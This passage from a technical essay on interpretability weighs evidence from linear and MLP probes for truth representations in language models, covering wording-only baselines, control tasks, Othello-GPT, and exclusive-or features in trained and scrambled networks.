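In the cities dataset, half of the statements are true, so the label's variance is 0.25. If $O$ is only the city's name, knowing $O$ leaves the variance at 0.25, because each city has one true and one false statement, so the floor is 0. The full statement determines the label, so the ceiling is 1 and a probe can score up to 1 above the floor.

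For published truth probes, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance and describes each statement by its short sequences of words and characters. Garg's floor is the accuracy that a classifier reaches on held-out statements after training on these descriptions with the probe's own training labels. The classifier is a linear model, an MLP or a set of small decision trees, whichever does best on validation data. Under the formal definition, the floor would be close to 1 and leave almost no headroom, because the description almost fully specifies the statement, and the statement and the facts of the world together determine the label. Garg's floor instead measures how well a classifier can learn to predict the labels from wording. An untrained network provides a similar measure, but Garg's floor doesn't require running one.

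Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for truth because no classifier could learn the missing facts from the labels. If the true ceiling is lower, $U_H$ is too low. But a better text classifier would raise the floor and lower $U_H$. Garg therefore treats the values as approximate.

### Wording-only scores for truth datasets

Garg computed floors for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. The floor was 0.46 on cities, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.52, and 0.45 on neg_cities. Separating paired statements at random may have pushed both slightly below 0.5. The floors for most of the other datasets were also close to chance, though common_claim_true_false, a set of varied general claims, reached 0.62. The floors were 0.99 on larger_than and 0.97 on smaller_than. A linear classifier with no prior information about numbers had learned their order from the labels, so a probe trained and tested on one of these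 datasets can score almost no higher than the floor.

The wording can contain cues even when the floor is low. Garg also found that the letters in place names predict the places' coordinates worldwide with an $R^2$ of 0.61. The spelling of a city's name is therefore a clue to its country, yet the floor on cities was at chance. To use this clue, a classifier would have to learn the spelling patterns and compare the country they suggest with the stated one, from about a thousand true/false labels.

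Transfer between datasets is harder to explain by wording. The next table compares text classifiers with the mass-mean probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on the same statements. sp_en_trans contains statements about the meanings of Spanish words, and neg_sp_en_trans contains their negations.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
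| larger_than and smaller_than | sp_en_trans | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities and neg_cities | neg_sp_en_trans | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | neg_cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| larger_than | smaller_than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top row, $U_H$ is $(0.97-0.49)/(1-0.49)$, or 0.94. The network must have contributed nearly all of this performance, but a text classifier trained on number words could hardly have done better than chance on Spanish vocabulary. The comparison rules out cues in the wording, but the probe could still be detecting a correlate of truth that the network computes, such as the probability it assigns to the statement.

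The bottom two rows are much less favourable to the probes. A classifier that has learned the order of the numbers from larger_than gets every statement in smaller_than wrong. The 13B probe gets nearly all of them wrong, scoring 0.07, and the 70B probe scores close to chance. Garg is right not to calculate $U_H$ when the floor is well below chance, because against a floor of 0.00, flipping a coin would appear to recover half of the headroom.

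The 0.35 floor for neg_cities is partly an artefact of how Garg chose the classifier. No classifier could predict the labels of held-out cities statements, so the validation data gave little basis for choosing one, and a set of decision trees scored slightly higher than the rest. The trees had memorised individual city-country pairs, whose labels are reversed in neg_cities. The linear classifier would have given a floor of 0.47. Chance is the fairer baseline here, and against it the 13B probe transfers moderately well while the 70B probe fails.

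### Cues in question-answering and Wikidata statements

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets from balanced templates, but many other collections of true and false text are easier to classify by style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, using one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. They described each answer by six surface features, including length, number of negations and amount of hedging. Logistic regression on these features, without the questions, separated the answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Negation was the most useful cue, since the right response to a misconception is often a denial. On HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, the AUROC was 0.973, and the invented answers averaged 11.2 words compared with 2.3 for the correct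 ones.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested probes and other detectors of false answers against a different text-only control, which scores how similar the wording of a false answer is to that of a reference answer. This score had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.98 on four datasets, including TruthfulQA and HaluEval, and about 0.50 on two others, including HaluBench. Since the SAPLMA probe reached 0.91 on HaluBench, they concluded that it was detecting a genuine internal signal there.

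That conclusion is doubtful. Namjoo and colleagues point out that HaluBench copies 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and their six features separate the copied examples with an AUROC of 0.971. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 examples from HaluBench. If they sampled evenly, about two thirds came from HaluEval QA, and SAPLMA could have scored well largely by detecting long answers. A text-only control can rule out only the cues it measures, and similarity to a reference answer is a poor measure of length.

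Careful dataset construction doesn't remove every cue either. In the Wikidata5M statements of *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, each false ending is the true ending for some other subject, and the test set uses kinds of fact not seen in training. The paper also discards any fact whose subject and ending share a word. Yet for statements about people's given names, a text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 from a single statement. For example, the similar spellings in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" suggest that the statement is true.

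### What a chance score on random weights leaves open

The result from Bao and colleagues rules out the explanation that their probes achieved perfect scores by deriving truth from word identity and the training labels. They conclude more broadly that simple probes cannot construct a truth direction by themselves. This does not follow for the MLP, because a random network contains neither the facts nor a comparison of the statement with them. The MLP might still be able to make that comparison itself if the network supplied the facts.

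Consider again the dataset with only two countries, and suppose the test cities are new and their names give no clue to where they are. Ideal probes would then have these AUROCs:

| What the activation contains | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| The words only, as in an untrained network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The city's actual country and the stated country, not yet compared | 0.5 | 1 |
| The result of the comparison | 1 | 1 |

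An MLP probe scores 0.5 on the untrained network and 1 on the trained one, whether the trained network has compared the city's country with the one in the statement or has only recalled the city's country. We therefore can't use the increase to distinguish the two cases. A text-only score has the same limitation as a control, because the text doesn't contain the recalled facts either. The untrained network shows that the facts came from training, but the probe may still have compared the two countries itself.

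The increase is more informative for a linear probe, which in this example cannot make the comparison itself. But a network with random weights also lacks every correlate of truth that a trained network learns, including how strongly it associates a city with a country, so the increase could come from one of these correlates rather than from truth.

A better control for the MLP would be a network that has learned the facts but not yet how to compare them with a statement. The small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained were in this state between about 1,000 and 7,500 training batches. Fitting an MLP in that interval would measure how much of the comparison the probe can do by itself.

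Large models may not have such a clear stage. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a linear probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
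| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The two measures rise together, probably because training keeps introducing new facts while the model learns to use the old ones. At step 10,000 the model could complete more than half of the facts, but a linear probe could already detect some of the difference between true and false contexts. An MLP probe's score at that step would reflect comparisons made by both the network and the probe.

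## Linear and nonlinear truth probes compared

An MLP probe can score perfectly on a trained network and at chance on an untrained one even if the probe itself makes the final comparison that determines whether a statement is true. To test whether the network or the probe makes this comparison, researchers often train a linear probe on the same activations. If the MLP does no better than the linear probe, they conclude that the network already represents truth linearly. If the MLP does much better, either the network represents truth nonlinearly or the MLP is computing whether the statement is true.

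When a linear probe and an MLP probe score equally well, most of the evidence comes from the linear probe's score. If the linear probe separates held-out true and false statements almost perfectly, some direction in the activations separates them, regardless of the MLP's score. Comparing the probes adds information only when the linear probe falls short, because the MLP might then find something the linear probe missed.

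Even then, an MLP that finds nothing more is weak evidence that there is nothing more to find. Two ReLU units can reproduce any weighted sum,

$$w\cdot h + b = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w\cdot h-b),$$

so an MLP with the best possible weights is never worse than a linear probe. If it does score lower, its training is at fault, and the same faulty training could make it miss a nonlinear signal. The number of labels matters too. An MLP could compare a city's actual country with the stated one by using one hidden unit per country, but it is unlikely to learn this from a few hundred statements.

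If the MLP scores much higher than the linear probe, there are several possible explanations. The language model may store truth in a nonlinear form that a later layer decodes, or it may represent only the items to be compared, such as the two countries, so that the probe does the comparison itself. The MLP may also have memorised more labels. Finally, the researcher may have probed for the wrong variable, as happened with a network trained on a board game.

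### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict moves in Othello. Its only input was the list of moves so far, with each move represented by a token for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It was not given the rules or the board position. After the model was trained on 20 million randomly generated legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

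Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers, in per cent.

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

In "Emergent World Representations", training the network on Othello games barely helped the linear probe, but it cut the MLP probe's error rate to 1.7%. The paper concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

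Most of the linear probes' errors were probably about colour. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong on 47% of squares, so 47% are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, which is close to the linear probes' error rates on the trained networks.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. For both players, a legal move in Othello must trap the opponent's discs between the player's own. To predict legal moves, the network needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move, not which are black. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", a linear probe predicted the board almost perfectly.

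The relation between the two sets of labels explains the MLP's advantage. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ if it is Black's turn and $-1$ if it is White's. The disc's colour, with black as $+1$, is then

$$c = m\,t.$$

If the activation also indicates whose turn it is, an MLP can multiply the two numbers. This is the same calculation needed to decide whether two countries match, and a linear probe cannot do it.

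The MLP's score was good evidence that the network tracks the board. Li and colleagues supported this by editing activations, which changed the predicted moves as expected. The score was misleading only about how the network encodes the board. Their random-network control could not reveal this problem, because a random network doesn't track who owns each disc and so gives the MLP no useful features to multiply.

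If an MLP greatly outperformed a linear probe on truth, researchers should therefore check whether a linear probe could predict some related variable from which truth follows. But if they try enough labels, they will eventually find one that a linear probe can predict. The labels "mine" and "yours" are convincing because the rules of Othello depend on them.

### The gap in selectivity

Memorising is easier to test for than computation. In their study of word forms, Li and Subramani compared the two types of probe by subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's:

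$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathrm{Sel}_{\mathrm{MLP}} - \mathrm{Sel}_{\mathrm{linear}}.$$

Selectivity is itself a difference between real and control accuracy, so we can rearrange the gap as

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \big(A^{\mathrm{real}}_{\mathrm{MLP}} - A^{\mathrm{real}}_{\mathrm{linear}}\big) - \big(A^{\mathrm{control}}_{\mathrm{MLP}} - A^{\mathrm{control}}_{\mathrm{linear}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the MLP's advantage on the real labels and the second is its advantage on random ones. In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, the advantages were 0.1 and 21.6 points, so the gap was $-21.5$ points.

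The linear probes in that study were more selective on average, so the gap was negative for both tasks. It was consistently negative for a word's base form but varied much more for grammatical features and was sometimes close to zero for them. Li and Subramani take a negative gap to mean that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure.

That reading is too strong, because linear probes were already more than 90% accurate on grammatical features in most of the languages. An MLP therefore had less than 10 points left to gain on the real labels but could gain far more on the random ones. In such cases the gap can easily be negative even if the MLP's entire gain on the real task is genuine.

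For truth, the gap in selectivity between the MLP and the linear probe depends heavily on how the data are split. If the test cities are all new, both probes score about 50% on the entity-level control task, so the gap equals the difference in their real accuracy. If every city appears in both the training and test sets, the linear probe may memorise nearly all the random labels, which leaves the MLP little room to do better on the control task. The gap is informative only between these extremes, where the linear probe memorises some labels and the MLP memorises more.

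A positive gap would make memorising a less likely explanation of the MLP's advantage, but the MLP could still be computing the answer itself. Suppose the language model never compares the countries, but the MLP does. If a linear probe scores 75% on the real labels and 60% on the control, while the MLP scores 95% and 65%, the gap is $+15$ points.

### Results on the same activations

MLP probes for truth have rarely done much better than linear ones. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained both types on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each compressed to about 4 bits per weight. The MLP had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. Each of the four datasets supplied up to 400 items: questions with right or wrong answers from TruthfulQA and HaluEval, claims checked against Wikipedia from FEVER, and a synthetic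 set of simple facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probe and then the MLP, each at its best layer.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 / 0.914 | 0.904 / 0.908 | 0.915 / 0.925 |
| FEVER | 0.955 / 0.953 | 0.960 / 0.959 | 0.921 / 0.927 |
| HaluEval QA | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.997 / 0.998 |
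| Synthetic | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.998 / 0.999 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The linear probe and the MLP differ by at most 0.01 in all 12 cases. In the bottom two rows, the linear probe's score was already so close to the maximum that the MLP could barely improve on it. The HaluEval scores may also have little to do with truth, because the false answers in that dataset are much longer than the true ones, and a linear probe could detect length.

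The results on TruthfulQA and FEVER are more informative, though each test set had only about 80 items. At that size, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, so these tests could miss a small advantage for the MLP. With about 280 training items, the MLP also had little chance of learning a complicated comparison. Aiersilan is justified in calling the signal approximately linear, mainly because the linear probes did well.

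Aiersilan found that the linear probe and the MLP performed almost identically at every layer. If the network first gathered the information needed to judge a statement's truth and combined it a few layers later, the MLP might have done better in the layers between.

On the synthetic set, the linear probe's AUROC rounds to 1.00, so a better cut-off would have made it almost perfectly accurate. At the cut-off used, 0.5, it was less accurate than the MLP for all three models: 93.3% against 98.8% for Llama, 91.3% against 97.5% for Mistral, and 96.3% against 99.2% for Qwen. Accuracy depends on the cut-off, unlike AUROC, so these gaps don't contradict the AUROCs.

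Short training may have left the linear probe's scores off centre. With 280 training items in batches of 128, 30 passes through the data gave about 90 updates. At the learning rate used, those updates could move the probe's constant term by only about 0.09.

The synthetic set contains 200 true items but draws on only 78 facts, so many of the items must be repeats. A random split would put copies of the same statement in both the training and test sets, and either type of probe could benefit from memorising them.

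### Medical questions and legal claims

Harder questions leave the MLP more room to improve. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and with one wrong answer. They had a language model rewrite each pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, a clinical note and internet slang. They split the data by question, training their probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and testing them on the other 100 in all four styles.

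Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, an MLP with 128 hidden units beat logistic regression by an average of 0.037 AUROC. The confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, and Mishra and colleagues concluded that the MLP extracts no meaningful additional signal.

Overlapping intervals are weak evidence for that conclusion. Both probes were tested on the same questions, so the differences between them are more certain than the separate intervals suggest. In an earlier version of the test, the MLP was also ahead on average in every style, by 0.011 to 0.039. The MLP therefore probably has a small advantage.

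However, this advantage need not mean that the models encode truth nonlinearly. The intervals overlapped in every combination except Llama-3-8B on clinical notes, where the MLP beat logistic regression by 0.059. A mass-mean probe, which is also linear, beat logistic regression by 0.046 in that combination, so most of the MLP's gain there could come from correcting logistic regression's poor choice of direction. Over all 16 combinations, the two linear probes were nearly equal, at 0.724 for mass-mean and 0.721 for logistic regression.

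The linear probes' modest scores don't imply that the networks encoded more information about truth in nonlinear form. When Llama-3-8B was asked whether a textbook-style answer was correct, the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.808 for the linear probe. The model probably lacked the information to judge many of the answers. Both scores may be slightly inflated, because the rewritten correct answers tended to be longer than the wrong ones.

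In *How Context Shapes Truth*, MLP probes did worse than linear ones. The study covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and eight sets of claims on subjects such as politics, science, films and corporate lobbying. Each model was instructed to support or refute a claim. The probes then predicted whether the position the model was about to defend was true, using the activation from which it would produce its first token. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, and mass-mean probes did reasonably well.

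An MLP can represent any linear probe, so the MLPs' lower scores reflect how they were trained more than how truth is encoded. Overfitting is a likely cause, since some of the datasets contained only 500 claims. The linear probes' success is still evidence that truth is encoded linearly, but the MLPs' lower scores don't strengthen that evidence.

### Statements in unfamiliar wording

These comparisons mostly use statements in ordinary wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested whether probes can read truth as easily when the wording is less familiar. The study altered the statements in four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, rearranging the words or translating them into French and Spanish. It then retrained the probes on each altered version, so lower scores would mean that truth was harder for these probes to read, not just that a probe trained on the original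 statements failed to transfer.

The study measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. It then fitted a line to each probe's AUROC scores against perplexity. The table gives the slopes and their standard errors for five models on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements. A more negative slope means that the score falls faster as perplexity rises.

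| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.47 ± 0.05 | −0.71 ± 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.43 ± 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 ± 0.26 | −1.53 ± 0.34 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.79 ± 0.14 | −1.45 ± 0.18 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 ± 0.11 | −0.68 ± 0.15 |

Both types of probe got worse. Across 32 combinations of model and dataset, excluding two Gemma models, the MLP's slope was steeper in 19 and the linear probe's in 11, with two ties. Most of the differences were within the margin of error. In three cases the difference was more than twice its standard error, and the MLP declined faster in all three. On the Gemma models, the linear probe's slope was 0.00 in seven of eight cases, most likely because the probe had learned nothing to begin with.

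The MLP degrades as much as the linear probe, and sometimes more. If unfamiliar wording only turned a linear encoding into a nonlinear one, the MLP should have kept its score while the linear probe's fell. The medical study found a similar pattern for probes that were not retrained. Average AUROC fell by 0.058 for the MLP and 0.053 for logistic regression when the text changed from textbook prose to the other styles.

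Some of the decline may be unrelated to truth. A typo in a city's name can prevent the model from recognising the city, and no probe could then recover the answer. Translation is harder to explain this way, because it lowered AUROC without making the text less predictable for the model.

Negation had almost no effect on either type of probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* takes this as a sign that the representations are robust to negation, but the probes were retrained and tested only on negated statements. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together could do just as well on these by reversing its answer. A better test would be to train one probe on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements.

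### Truth along two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used such mixtures and found that truth-related differences span two directions instead of one. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. They model an activation as approximately

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

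where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic. The vector $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while the separation along $t_P$ reverses under negation. For statements about cities, $\tau p$ is $+1$ exactly when the city is in the named country, so $t_P$ indicates whether the two belong together.

This model explains why some probes fail completely on negations. If a mass-mean probe trains only on affirmative statements, $p$ is always $+1$ and the probe's direction is $2(t_G+t_P)$. For a negated statement, its score relative to the average is

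$$2(t_G+t_P)\cdot\tau(t_G-t_P) = 2\tau\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\big).$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe ranks every true negation below every false one. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If $t_G$ is longer, as it may be in the middle layers, the same probe ranks negations correctly.

This kind of code is linear in the sense that it is linearly decodable. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are not parallel, some direction is perpendicular to $t_P$ but not to $t_G$, and a linear probe that uses this direction can classify both kinds of statement. But the code has more than one dimension, so a probe trained on only one kind of statement can easily pick the wrong direction.

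If an activation held only the match $m=\tau p$ and the polarity $p$, truth would be their product, $\tau = mp$, which an MLP can compute but a linear probe cannot. Comparing the two probes layer by layer on a mix of affirmative and negated statements would therefore be more informative than comparing them on affirmative statements alone. If the MLP's advantage disappeared in later layers, that would suggest that the network had combined the two features itself by then.

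The medical probes made the kind of errors this model predicts. The linear probe on Llama-3-8B gave a score of 0.000 to a correct answer stating that a drug was "not likely to be the causative agent". Mishra and colleagues attribute such errors to training mostly on affirmative answers.

### Why training might produce a linear code

Predicting the next word doesn't obviously require a network to represent truth, let alone linearly. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that representing truth helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear together in text, as do false ones. After a false statement, a network predicts better if it relies less on memorised facts and gives more probability to the alternatives.

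A linear code is convenient because the network computes its scores for the next word by multiplying the final activation by a matrix. A truth signal along one direction can lower the score of the memorised answer and raise the others in that single step. The one-layer network has no later layer to decode a nonlinear signal, so it has to produce a linear one, which it does through normalization. A deep network could keep truth in nonlinear form through many layers before using it.

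The incentive to predict the next word also affects what the direction represents. The useful variable for prediction is whether the text so far comes from an accurate source. In an encyclopedia, this largely coincides with truth. But in a collection of popular myths, the network would predict best by assigning high probability to more myths, so a linear code learned for prediction might track the type of text as well as whether each statement is true.

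## What a selective linear probe still does not show

A linear probe can classify statements about new cities almost perfectly, memorise few random labels and score at chance on an untrained network, and still not show that the network represents truth. The probe may be detecting a by-product of other computations, or a property that happened to coincide with truth in its training data. Even if it does detect truth, the network may not use that information.

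### A feature with no evident use

In January 2024 Samuel Marks modified the cities dataset, which he had built with Max Tegmark, by putting "Alice:" in front of half of its statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement then had three yes-or-no properties: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. Marks recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

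The probes could detect the exclusive-or of any two of these properties (whether exactly one of them holds) with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. This is unsurprising for truth and "not", because their exclusive-or shows whether the city and the country belong together. But computing whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears has no obvious use in predicting text. A linear probe given only those two word-level features could not exceed 75% accuracy, so the activation must contain more than these two features.

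Marks also centred the affirmative and the negated statements separately, which makes it impossible for a linear probe to detect "not", but probes could still detect the exclusive-or. A similar experiment with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" gave the same result. This result may not hold for every model. Another researcher tried product reviews on a different model and reported, with low confidence, more than 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or.

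This matters because the case for linear probes rests largely on what they cannot compute. Code two properties $a$ and $b$ as $+1$ or $-1$, so that their product $ab$ carries the exclusive-or. Any function of the two can be written as

$$f(a,b) = k_0 + k_1 a + k_2 b + k_3\,ab,$$

since there are four cases to fit and four coefficients to choose. If the activation already contains $ab$, a linear probe can therefore fit all 16 labelings of the four cases.

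Each statement in a dataset might be a film review followed by "The sentiment of this review is positive" or "The sentiment of this review is negative". If most favourable reviews contain "great" and most unfavourable ones don't, a statement is usually true when "great" and "positive" are both present or both absent. A linear probe could then score well even if the network never computed the review's sentiment.

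Word-level control tasks do not detect a probe that has learned a rule about two words, because such a rule carries over to new sentences just as truth does. A text-only classifier that can combine words is a better check. Garg's classifier could combine words but scored at chance on the cities statements, so word combinations are unlikely to explain the probes' high scores on those statements.

### Why exclusive-or features predict poor transfer

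Suppose $a$ is truth and $b$ is some unrelated property that never varies in the training data, such as whether the statement is about geography. Let the activation contain

$$\alpha\,a\,u_a + \gamma\,ab\,u_{ab},$$

where $u_a$ and $u_{ab}$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. This has the same form as the model by Bürger and colleagues, with $b$ in place of negation. A mass-mean probe trained only on statements with $b=+1$ therefore gives new statements with $b=-1$ a score of $2a(\alpha^2-\gamma^2)$ relative to the average, and it can only guess if the two terms are equally strong. The general version is more worrying, because $b$ could be any property that the researcher did not think to vary.

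Linear probes often transfer better than this. Marks found that a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, although transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much poorer. One would expect this if most exclusive-or features are weaker than basic ones. With $\alpha = 2\gamma$, changing $b$ reduces the size of the score from $10\gamma^2$ to $6\gamma^2$ but doesn't change its sign, so the probe still classifies the statement correctly, though with less margin for noise.

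Weak features can still add up. If the exclusive-or of truth with each of $n$ unrelated properties has strength $\gamma$, and $k$ of those properties differ between training and test, the score becomes $2a\big(\alpha^2+(n-2k)\gamma^2\big)$. With $\alpha=2\gamma$ and ten such properties, the probe performs at chance when seven change and gives reversed answers when eight do. Transfer would get gradually worse as the test statements became less like the training ones, which is roughly how truth probes behave.

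Much of what a linear probe can read may depend on the conditions under which it was trained. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave language models a task in which the correct response to each nonsense word was "left" or "right", and a hidden switch reversed all the correct responses at once. A linear probe identified the switch's current state with 75.0% accuracy on average across layers. When they trained the probe under some task conditions and tested it under others, accuracy was 59.1%. The gap remained after they fine-tuned the models on similar tasks, although the two figures rose to 86.9% and 66.6%.

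### The scrambled network

Marks reran the probes on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with scrambled weights. Permuting the numbers within each weight matrix destroys what the network learned but preserves many of the weights' statistical properties. Linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since scrambling preserves word identity. But they did no better than 75% on the exclusive-or of the two, and they could not read truth at all. (Some scores were below 50%, because the random split had separated paired statements.)

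The exclusive-or therefore gives the same result as truth in this test. Training can evidently make a feature readable even if the network has no clear use for it.

### Chance in high dimensions

Perhaps activations have so many dimensions that some direction will match almost any simple combination of features. This has good theoretical support. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that if few inputs are on at once, a linear readout from a sufficiently wide one-layer ReLU network with random weights can recover, with small error, whether both inputs in any given pair are on. If the readout can also recover the separate inputs $a$ and $b$, it can recover their exclusive-or, which equals $a+b-2ab$ when inputs are coded as 0 and 1.

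*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) showed the effect in a simulation. The simulation turned two hidden numbers into 256 random cosine waves and passed these through a ReLU network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly.

The scrambled LLaMA has as many dimensions as the trained one, so chance alone does not explain Marks's result. But the theorem and the simulation concern networks that receive clean inputs. In a scrambled LLaMA, information about "Alice" reaches the full stop only through random attention, and the product of that information with "not" may be too faint for a probe to learn from about 2,400 statements.

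In a small simulation by another researcher, the exclusive-or of two inputs was readable after ten random ReLU layers only if the input vector repeated each feature many times. Trained language models often encode the same feature in many places. Training could therefore make exclusive-ors readable by making the basic features redundant, without the network learning the exclusive-or itself.

### Interference between useful features

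Another explanation is that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. If the same attention heads carry both features to the full stop, for example, they have less capacity for one when they are also carrying the other. Suppose the vector for $a$ is $v+\delta$ when $b=+1$ and $v-\delta$ when $b=-1$. The activation then contains

$$a(v+b\,\delta) = a\,v + ab\,\delta,$$

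so a probe can read the exclusive-or along $\delta$, although no part of the network was trained to compute it. Marks favoured a related idea, that the network computes many useful features that each correlate weakly with combinations of $a$ and $b$, and that the probe adds up these weak signals.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a mechanism of this kind in a toy network. The network has 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU units. Newgas trained it so that a linear readout could compute, for every pair of inputs, whether both were on. The units learned to give each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or $-0.25$. For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups. Group A gives both inputs the positive weight, B1 only the first, B2 only the second, and C neither. The table gives each group's approximate output, ignoring the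 other inputs.

| First input | Second input | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout for "both are on" is $4(A+C-B1-B2)$. The four columns are linearly independent, so every other function of the two inputs is readable too. The exclusive-or, for example, is $\tfrac{20}{3}(B1+B2)-\tfrac{40}{3}C$. The network never had to produce the exclusive-or, which became readable as a by-product of training for "both are on".

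The weights for the exclusive-or have a Euclidean norm about 2.4 times as large as those for a single input. If both fit the training labels equally well, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will favour the single input. This may also explain why probes transfer as well as they do.

Newgas's result does not show that LLaMA-2-13B works this way. The toy network gave a similar pattern when Newgas froze its first layer at random values. If LLaMA worked the same way, one might have expected the scrambled LLaMA to contain the exclusive-or as well. The theorem raises the same puzzle.

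### Why derived features are weaker

In Marks's data, "not" lay along the direction in which the activations varied most and "Alice" along the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found the same tendency under controlled conditions in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the single input accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

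The gap arises partly because networks learn simple features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the harder feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that a network can compute a nonlinear feature, such as an exclusive-or, in several ways that are not linearly equivalent, so the feature's variance tends to spread over more dimensions.

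These results make it less surprising that basic features dominate. They don't explain why LLaMA-2-13B represents the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" at all, because Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks to compute the harder feature. No later study appears to have traced how such a combination arises in a language model. Interference seems the most plausible explanation, since it fits both the scrambled network and the low variance, but the evidence for it comes from toy networks.

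It would help to report how much of the variation in the activations truth accounts for, alongside the probe's accuracy. Kutluozen and colleagues call this reverse predictivity. For a balanced set of true and false statements it is

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert^2}{4\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_h},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations and its trace is their total variance. In the simulation, the two hidden numbers explained about 20% of the variance in wide random networks and 99% in networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights, though a linear probe recovered them almost perfectly from both.

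The measure shows how prominent a feature is, which can differ from how much the network relies on it. A low value for truth would therefore not establish that the model relies little on truth. A language model encodes thousands of other things, and in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues the network computed the low-variance feature perfectly.

### When truth and another label coincide

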